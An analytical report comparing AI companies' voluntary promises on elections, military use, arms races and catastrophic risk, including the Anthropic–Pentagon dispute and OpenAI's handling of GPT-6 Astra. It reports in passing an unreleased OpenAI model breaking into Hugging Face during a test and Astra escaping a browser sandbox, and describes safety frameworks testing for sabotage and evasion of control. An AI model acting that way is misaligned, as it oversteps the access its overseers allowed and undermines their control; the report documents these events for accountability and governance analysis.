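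It also found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election in 2024. Crediting the accord for that would require some evidence of what the companies would have done without it. To make future accords easier to check, the centre recommended that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, with outside experts supervising the auditors.

#### Whether the companies renewed it

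The commitments ran only "through 2024", and the companies do not appear to have renewed them for 2026. The Munich Security Conference lists a discussion in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024 and a roundtable in February 2025 as follow-up events, but no new text. In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies individually, asking each to commit to measures such as visible watermarks and channels for reporting impersonation. His letter cites the 2024 accord but mentions no successor (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media*, 2026).

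Civil society groups made a similar appeal to company executives that June in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). By October, senior Democrats in Congress were warning companies of "backsliding" on election security, according to DiMolfetta's *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (2026).

### AI in the 2026 midterm campaign

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 campaigns. For the midterms, it had counted at least 164 ads and $80 million in spending by early September (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026, *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*). By 11 October, it had found 220 videos and more than $137 million in spending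 (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later total of $187 million, over 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

Campaigns paid these sums to promote the ads, which may have cost very little to make. Some of the videos used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake, and were not deceptive.

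More than 70% of the 220 videos carried no disclosure that AI had made any part of them. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. Goldin (2026), in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms*, found that the problem persisted even in states with laws on the subject.

Republican campaigns and political action committees accounted for 81% of the ads and 88% of the spending in the October count. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Fortune that Republican voters were more likely to accept the technology because their leaders had supported it. In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of the Democratic candidate, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender.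 Other ads placed opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026).

Developers had promised to prevent only some of these uses. OpenAI's formal ban on political campaigning covers all of them, even the handshake, if the campaign used an OpenAI tool. Its ban on deceptive election activity would cover an invented speech. The Munich accord might have covered the Talarico video if viewers could have found the video convincing, but the accord had expired and had never obliged developers to refuse such a request.

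OpenAI and Google promised to put hidden signals, which software can read but television viewers can't, in the media their tools produce. OpenAI acknowledges that a determined user can remove them. Meta's labels apply to advertising on its own platforms. None of these measures requires a campaign to tell television viewers that it used AI.

The published counts sort the ads by party and sponsor. To establish that a particular developer failed to enforce its policy, an investigator would also need to know which tool made each ad. Direct tests of the tools are more informative. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) repeated the Brennan Center's spring tests on six image generators in October 2026 and found real safety improvements at only one company.

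### A non-subversion duty that outsiders could check

Testing of this kind could be written into the promise itself. A redraft of principle 17 might read:

> From 1 January 2028, Company X will block at least 95% of Laboratory Y's test requests for realistic images, video or audio that show a candidate in a national election saying or doing something they did not. X may fulfil such a request if the candidate has consented or if the output is visibly labelled as AI-made. Y will run the tests in each of the 12 weeks before the election and publish each week's result within seven days. For every week below 95%, X will pay $5 million to Charity Z, which may sue for the money. From the same date, X will publish the name of every public body that buys access to its models, and the purpose, within 30 days of signing the contract. If the law requires secrecy, X will give these details to the legislative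 committee that oversees that body. X may change these terms only after a year's public notice, and never in the 12 weeks before a national election.

The first paragraph deals with manipulation and answers all five questions. It avoids most of Hibbard's objection because nobody has to define a healthy society to count blocked requests. The exception for labels allows satire. The penalty goes to a charity because a laboratory that collected it would profit from finding failures. The 95% figure is debatable, since a stricter filter would also block more legitimate requests, such as a news programme's reconstruction of a real event.

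The second paragraph, on concentrated power, is weaker. It lets legislators and the public see who is acquiring the technology, but it does not define how much power is too much or set a penalty. X could also leave a contract off the list, and outsiders would notice only if the buyer disclosed it or the purchase appeared in government spending records.

A campaign that X turned away could still use a competitor's tool or run a downloaded model on its own computers. The number of fake ads would probably not fall much unless the other makers of popular video tools accepted the same terms.

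## Comparing the promises on arms races

"Arms race" has two senses in discussions of AI. In the military sense, states compete to build weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. In the commercial sense, companies hurry to build more capable models and skimp on safety to stay ahead. The Future of Life Institute has a separate Asilomar principle for each. Principle 18 is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". Under Principle 5, "Race Avoidance", teams developing AI should actively cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards.

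The title of principle 18, "AI Arms Race", could cover other kinds of race, but according to a note in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Arms Race Principle* (2017), the principle concerns only lethal autonomous weapons. Hibbard welcomed principle 18 but also worried about economic and political races. He expected an economic race to leave the owners of large AI systems enormously rich while people who had lost their jobs lived on subsistence payments.

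A company can keep one promise while breaking the other. It could refuse every military contract and still skip safety tests to beat a rival, or it could sell targeting software to an army and wait patiently for outside testers to finish. Few sets address both:

| Set | Autonomous weapons | Safety in a commercial race |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles (2017) | An arms race should be avoided | Teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners |
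| OpenAI Charter (2018) | Only by implication: OpenAI will avoid enabling uses that harm humanity | OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-minded project that is close to general AI, and assist it |
| Google's AI principles (2018) | Google will not build weapons designed to hurt people | No promise to hold back |
| Google's AI principles (revised 2025) | No ban; Google promises oversight and respect for international law | No promise to hold back |
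| OECD Recommendation (2019) | Not mentioned | No promise to hold back |
| White House commitments (2023) and Seoul commitments (2024) | Not mentioned | Some sharing of information about risks |
| OpenAI's principles (April 2026) | Not mentioned | OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with other developers |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Not among the four promises | Not among the four promises |
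| Dumfries House Principles (2026) | Not among the ten principles | Caution at the frontier, but nothing about rivals |

Only the Asilomar principles explicitly address both the race between AI developers and the race in autonomous weapons, but they do not commit any particular company. The pledges that governments brokered leave out autonomous weapons, perhaps because those governments also buy weapons. The two promises that did commit a named company, OpenAI's on competition and Google's on weapons, both date from 2018.

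### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its Charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

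This promise in the OpenAI Charter is the most demanding one about the commercial race in any of the sets. It names the company, uses a firm verb and would require OpenAI to give up its central ambition. The trigger is much weaker, because someone has to judge that the other project has good values, takes safety seriously, will probably succeed within two years and is ahead of OpenAI. The Charter does not assign these judgments to anyone. In practice this leaves them to OpenAI, whose executives never have to step aside if they think that a rival is careless or that their own company is in the lead.

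A rival could also meet one condition but not the other. If OpenAI's board gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI a 65% chance, the rival would have passed the "typical" threshold, but the board could say that the rival wasn't about to build AGI first. Even if everyone agreed that the trigger had been met, "stop competing" could mean anything from halting all training to withdrawing a single product. The rival would also have to accept the help, and competition authorities might object to the deal.

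The clause would take effect just when OpenAI was most tempted to break it. In the earlier formula, the gain *G* from carrying on would be enormous, while the chance *p* of anyone proving a breach would be close to zero. A better clause would give the decision to someone else. For example, five outside researchers could publish an estimate for each leading developer every January, and OpenAI would have 90 days to open talks with any rival they put above 50%.

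OpenAI has never announced that a project met the condition, although it has cited the clause as a safeguard. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The principles Altman published in April 2026 omit it. In the closest passage, he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before proceeding further. This is a forecast and doesn't oblige OpenAI to give way to anyone. Euronews reported the omission as the end of the promise. It also quoted a blog post in which Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and argued for sharing the technology so broadly that no one holds the ring. On that view, putting everyone's effort behind one leading project looks less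 attractive than it did in 2018.

OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026, with the clause intact. That same month, OpenAI (2026) said that the five new principles guided its work, but did not say that they replaced the Charter. Either the clause remains in force, or OpenAI dropped it without the explanation that Altman promised for such changes.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google made its pledge after an outcry over Project Maven, a contract under which its AI helped the US military analyse drone footage. It did not renew the contract, and in 2018 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles. *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) reports that these included a list of four "Applications we will not pursue": weapons, surveillance, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and uses that violate international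 law.

The pledge was narrower than that summary suggests. According to The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025), Pichai had ruled out weapons designed to hurt people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google could therefore sell an army software for planning deliveries, or sell a police force a surveillance tool that Google considered within those norms. Still, an outsider who learned that Google was building a missile guidance system would have known it had broken the pledge.

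Google removed the list on 4 February 2025, though it had still been on the website on 30 January. In *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) compared the page with old screenshots to identify what had been removed. Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep its work in line with "user goals", its responsibilities to society, and generally accepted standards of human rights and international law (quoted in the Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons*, 2025).

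The new text replaces a ban on a product with a process that Google can apply to any product. Google decides what oversight is "appropriate". Aligning with "user goals" is also an odd safeguard when the user is an army, since its goals may include killing people. International law is a real limit, but it permits many weapons that the 2018 pledge excluded.

James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the revision in a blog post, arguing that the technology had "evolved rapidly" since 2018. Google also said that democracies should lead in AI development, guided by values such as freedom and equality. The post did not mention the promises that Google had removed. AFP's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration, though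 the timing alone doesn't establish a motive.

Rapid change is a good reason to revise a document but a weak reason to drop this promise, since a weapon designed to hurt people is much the same thing in 2025 as in 2018. The argument about democracies is stronger, because if authoritarian states are going to arm themselves with AI, a democracy whose best engineers refuse to help could lose a war. But each side can reason this way, which is how arms races usually start. Hassabis had signed the Asilomar principles, including principle 18, which opposes a race in autonomous weapons. He did not clearly contradict it, because the principle doesn't cover what a company should do when other countries are already building such weapons.

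The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, accused Google of breaking its promise, although strictly Google withdrew it. EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) describes the new language as vague enough to allow military weapons and surveillance.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Google and OpenAI revised their own principles. In 2026 a customer punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two of its limits on military use.

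US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let the military use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the prohibitions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used Claude.

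In autumn 2025 the defence department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

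Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably. That objection would weaken as models improved. He objected to surveillance on the more lasting ground that AI allows monitoring on a scale that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department argued that a supplier should not be able to veto lawful military operations. Emil Michael, a department official, cited a time when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding,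 and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to that use.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable argument for buying from someone else, but the government went much further. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

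#### Two courts, two answers

Because each law sends challenges to a different court, Anthropic had to sue twice. It won in San Francisco and lost in Washington:

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Decision | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the department by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
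| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever their motive |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Struck down that designation and blocked the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott | Left the other designation in place |

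Lin found that the government's actions did not fit its stated fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden flaws.

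The Washington majority took that danger more seriously. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department can't use old versions indefinitely. The judges held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", though they did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". They had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252, which has a narrower definition, but they disagreed with Lin about why the government had acted. They considered Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. If that view prevails, a company will have more legal protection when it argues for a principle than when it insists on one in a contract.

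Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as aimed at deliberate subversion, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to choose between accepting the department's demands and risking the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, shared some of this concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the ruling troubling and objects to the uncertainty it creates for contractors.

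On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law still excludes Claude from the department's supply chain.

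### Who lost, and who could have objected in law

In each case the people with most to lose from weaker principles had no legal right to insist on the old ones:

| Change | Who stood to lose | Who could object in law |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI leaves the promise to stop competing out of its 2026 principles | Any safety-minded rival that might have received help, and anyone a rushed system might harm | No one under the Charter; a rival could enforce a separate agreement if it had signed one |
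| Google drops its weapons pledge | People whom its weapons or surveillance tools might harm, and staff who joined because of the pledge | No one under the pledge; an employee or customer could if their own contract repeated it |
| The US government punishes Anthropic for keeping its limits | Anthropic, and contractors that relied on Claude | Anthropic, using constitutional and procurement law |

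Anthropic could sue because the government had harmed it, not because anyone had broken a promise. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars. If Anthropic had instead accepted "all lawful uses" on 27 February, the Americans protected by its surveillance limit would have had no contract to enforce and probably no way to learn how the military used Claude.

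Here, the gain *G* in the earlier formula must also include any punishment that a company avoids by breaking its promise. Avoiding punishment was worth billions to Anthropic, and no law or contract penalised it for dropping the limits. It kept them anyway, so conviction or concern for its reputation must have strongly influenced its decision. A drafter can't rely on every company to make the same choice.

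Even a complete court victory for Anthropic would not preserve the limits on the military's use of AI. Lin (2026) made clear in a preliminary order in March that the Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could switch suppliers. Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon collapsed. The courts can at most protect a company's freedom to keep its promise. Congress would have to pass a law to stop the military from using any supplier's AI for mass surveillance.

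## Comparing the promises on catastrophic risk

A promise about catastrophic risk has to specify what counts as a catastrophe, what the company tests for, which result triggers action, and what that action is. The Asilomar principles specify none of these. Under principle 21, efforts need only be in proportion to expected impact. In principle 22, the Future of Life Institute calls for "strict safety and control measures" on AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps to build a better one, which then helps to build one that is better still. The word "designed" leaves a large gap, because a company could build a model to write ordinary software and later discover that it also speeds up AI research.

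Later texts specify more of what earlier ones left open. Companies rewrite their safety frameworks often, so the table gives the date of each version. The two most detailed frameworks are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Set | What counts as catastrophe | What the company tests for | Threshold | What happens at the threshold | Does a rival's conduct excuse the company? |
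|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar 21 (2017) | "Catastrophic or existential risks", undefined | Nothing specific | None | Proportionate effort | Not addressed |
| Asilomar 22 (2017) | Rapid self-improvement or self-replication | Nothing specific | None | "Strict" measures | Not addressed |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | "Severe risks", which each company defines | Risks before release and, "as appropriate", during training | Each company sets its own | No development or release if safeguards can't keep the risk below it | No exception |
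| Chinese industry commitments (December 2024) | Undefined | Safety flaws, before release | None | Nothing stated | Not addressed |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Mostly verbal descriptions | Planned safeguards and published risk reports; delay only in some competitive situations | Often |
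| OpenAI (April 2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-improvement | "High" and "Critical" capability | Safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development too | Sometimes, on stated conditions |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Severe harm" | Weapons, hacking, manipulation, automated research, evading control | "Critical capability levels" | Internal review of a safety argument before release | Possibly; adoption may depend on other developers |
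| Meta (February 2025) | Devastating, large-scale and possibly irreversible harm | Hacking, chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a listed disaster | No release, or at the top level no further development | Indirectly, through the word "uniquely" |
| xAI (August 2025) | Large-scale harm from misuse or loss of control | Dangerous answers and dishonesty | For example, answering under 1 in 20 restricted questions | More safeguards, possibly a temporary shutdown | No express clause |

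OpenAI's definition is the easiest to apply. A cyberattack that cost $300 billion and killed no one would count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, but Anthropic would have to judge whether it had destabilized "global systems". Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, whose definition of catastrophic risk may differ from the one in the table.

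A precise definition can also exclude some risks. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked how well its models could persuade people. OpenAI dropped this category in April 2025 because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would address it through usage policies instead. Fortune (2025) described this as turning a mandatory test into a voluntary consideration. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning "entirely unpersuasive" and reported that OpenAI's own model o3 had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category.

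OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to quantify the danger of self-improving AI, the subject of Asilomar principle 22. OpenAI's Critical threshold is either a superhuman research agent or a generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic asks whether its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or whether automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if training normally becomes nine times more effective in a year, it would become 81 times (9 × 9) more effective at the doubled pace. These figures are debatable, but outsiders can at least argue about whether a company has reached them.

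### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* on 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. Others, including Nvidia, had joined by February 2025.

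The text groups eight commitments under three outcomes. Five concern the management of risk. Each company will:

- assess the risks of its most advanced models before releasing them and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it adequately reduced them, and explain how it chose those thresholds;
- explain how it will keep risks within the thresholds, including by protecting unreleased models from theft;
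- set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold;
- keep investing in its ability to do all this.

The sixth commitment, on accountability, is to give people inside the company the responsibility and resources to carry out the first five. Under the last two, on transparency, companies will report publicly on what they have done, unless this would increase risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information, and will explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing their models.

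The fourth commitment contains the strongest promise, that "in the extreme" a company will "not develop or deploy" a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. This goes further than a promise not to sell a dangerous product because it also covers the period before release, when thieves could steal the model or the model could do damage during testing.

It is therefore clear who made the promise and what they promised to do, but each company chooses the level of risk at which the promise applies. A company that set its threshold at a model that would probably kill a million people could release one that would probably kill 900,000 and still keep the Seoul promise. The signatories agreed to take advice on thresholds from "trusted actors", including their governments "as appropriate", but nobody has to approve the thresholds they choose. According to the UK government, 27 countries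 agreed at the same summit to work towards shared thresholds for severe risks. The next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, did not produce any.

The Paris summit was also the deadline for each signatory to publish a safety framework. About ten of the original 16 had published something by then. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before Seoul, Naver published one soon afterwards, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 did so in the weeks around the Paris summit. xAI released only a draft and promised a final version within three months, but published it in August 2025, about three months late. Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu were among those that missed the deadline. Publication is the easiest of the Seoul promises to check, so compliance with the others may well be lower.

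The commitments have remained voluntary. In *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly reports asking the British government when it would push for mandatory commitments, given reports that three of four developers had not yet provided the testing access they had agreed to at the previous summit. A government department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". Laws in the European Union and California have since made frameworks compulsory for some large developers, but they do not enforce the Seoul text.

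### The Chinese commitments

In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with close links to the government, published safety commitments. Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release by simulating attacks on them, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can and cannot do, and support safety research. An expanded version in July 2025 gave more attention to frontier risks and international cooperation.

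Much of this resembles the Seoul text, and Zhipu signed both. The main difference is that the Chinese companies did not promise to set thresholds or to stop if a model proved too dangerous. A signatory could test a model thoroughly, find that it helped novices make a biological weapon, and release it without breaking its promises, although the release might well violate Chinese law.

In July 2025, researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a closer Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. The framework is a proposal, so it binds a company only if the company adopts it.

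### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's handling of hacking ability in its model GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026 shows how a framework links test results to safeguards.

1. The company describes the harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a capability qualifies for tracking if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of AI, and either immediate or irreversible. Hacking qualifies because someone could use a model to attack military or industrial systems.
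2. It sets thresholds. A model has High hacking ability if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal.
3. It tests the model. OpenAI uses a version that rarely refuses requests, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. Astra scored 100% on a test called ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because Astra might have seen those problems in training, OpenAI wrote a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well, and along the way found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests by experts, it broke out of a browser's protective barrier and ran commands on the computer.
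4. It decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.
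5. It adds safeguards. A model with High ability needs them before release and one with Critical ability needs them during development as well. OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, monitored its actions and trained it to refuse more. In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
6. It releases the model or holds it back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, with stronger protections against harmful hacking. Later that month the company held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported.

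The process evidently changed what OpenAI did. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

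It is harder to say whether OpenAI followed its own text. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued other work under stricter controls. That would comply if the new requirements amounted to a Critical standard, but the framework had never defined one, so only OpenAI could judge whether they did. The company also wrote in 2025 that it "expect[ed]" to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced on 18 August that it would do so, but on 28 September, after Astra's release, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described new rules for training as work in progress. This was not strictly a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise.

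The steps also depend on the company recognising danger early enough. Before the Astra decision, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for the research stage as well as for release.

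Outsiders have little way to check these judgments. The Dukakis Institute, a Boston think tank, praised OpenAI for disclosing facts against its own interest but pointed out that OpenAI created the scale, set its "Critical" threshold and does the assessing. Even the staffing is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

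### Revision as the main weakness

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks. Tests go out of date, and a threshold written in 2023 may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But because each company writes its own framework, it can also lower a standard just before having to meet it.

Anthropic has published eight revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Some added checks. In April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Other revisions reduced what the company had to do. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its "ASL-3" security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it put that standard into effect for the first time, for a new model. Anthropic said that the main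 danger came from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. This may be correct, but the timing makes it difficult for outsiders to tell whether Anthropic narrowed the standard for that reason or because the narrower version was easier to meet.

#### What Anthropic changed about pausing

The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's original policy "implicitly" required it to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures, in wording that PC Gamer quotes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) more directly described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A footnote made an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent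 safeguards.

In the 2026 policy the general rule is gone. Anthropic now publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own, less demanding plans, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Whether it promises to delay depends on its competitors. The promises concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

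| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
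| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| At least one close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others and describes the kind of race that worries people most. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals all have models that can automate AI research, and one rival has poor safeguards. Anthropic would not have to delay, because it is not clearly ahead and its competitors have not all contained the risk. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases like this, which leaves the decision to its executives.

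Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and become more transparent and accountable.

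Transparency has improved. Anthropic now promises a risk report every three to six months and roughly annual third-party reviews of whether it followed its main procedures. It must get an outside review of a risk report's substance only if the report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or if the Trust asks for one. Anthropic describes the goals in its new safety "roadmap" as "not hard commitments".

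Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this version the policy's most significant update yet. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now regard any laboratory's safety promises as worthless. He asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

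Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause that only lets a careless rival take the lead could make everyone less safe. But a promise to pause is useful only when pausing would put a company at a disadvantage, and competition creates that disadvantage. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it could have kept the pledge until then and relied on the old footnote. The disagreement partly depends on whether a pause by one leading company would prompt governments or rivals to act, and there is little evidence either way.

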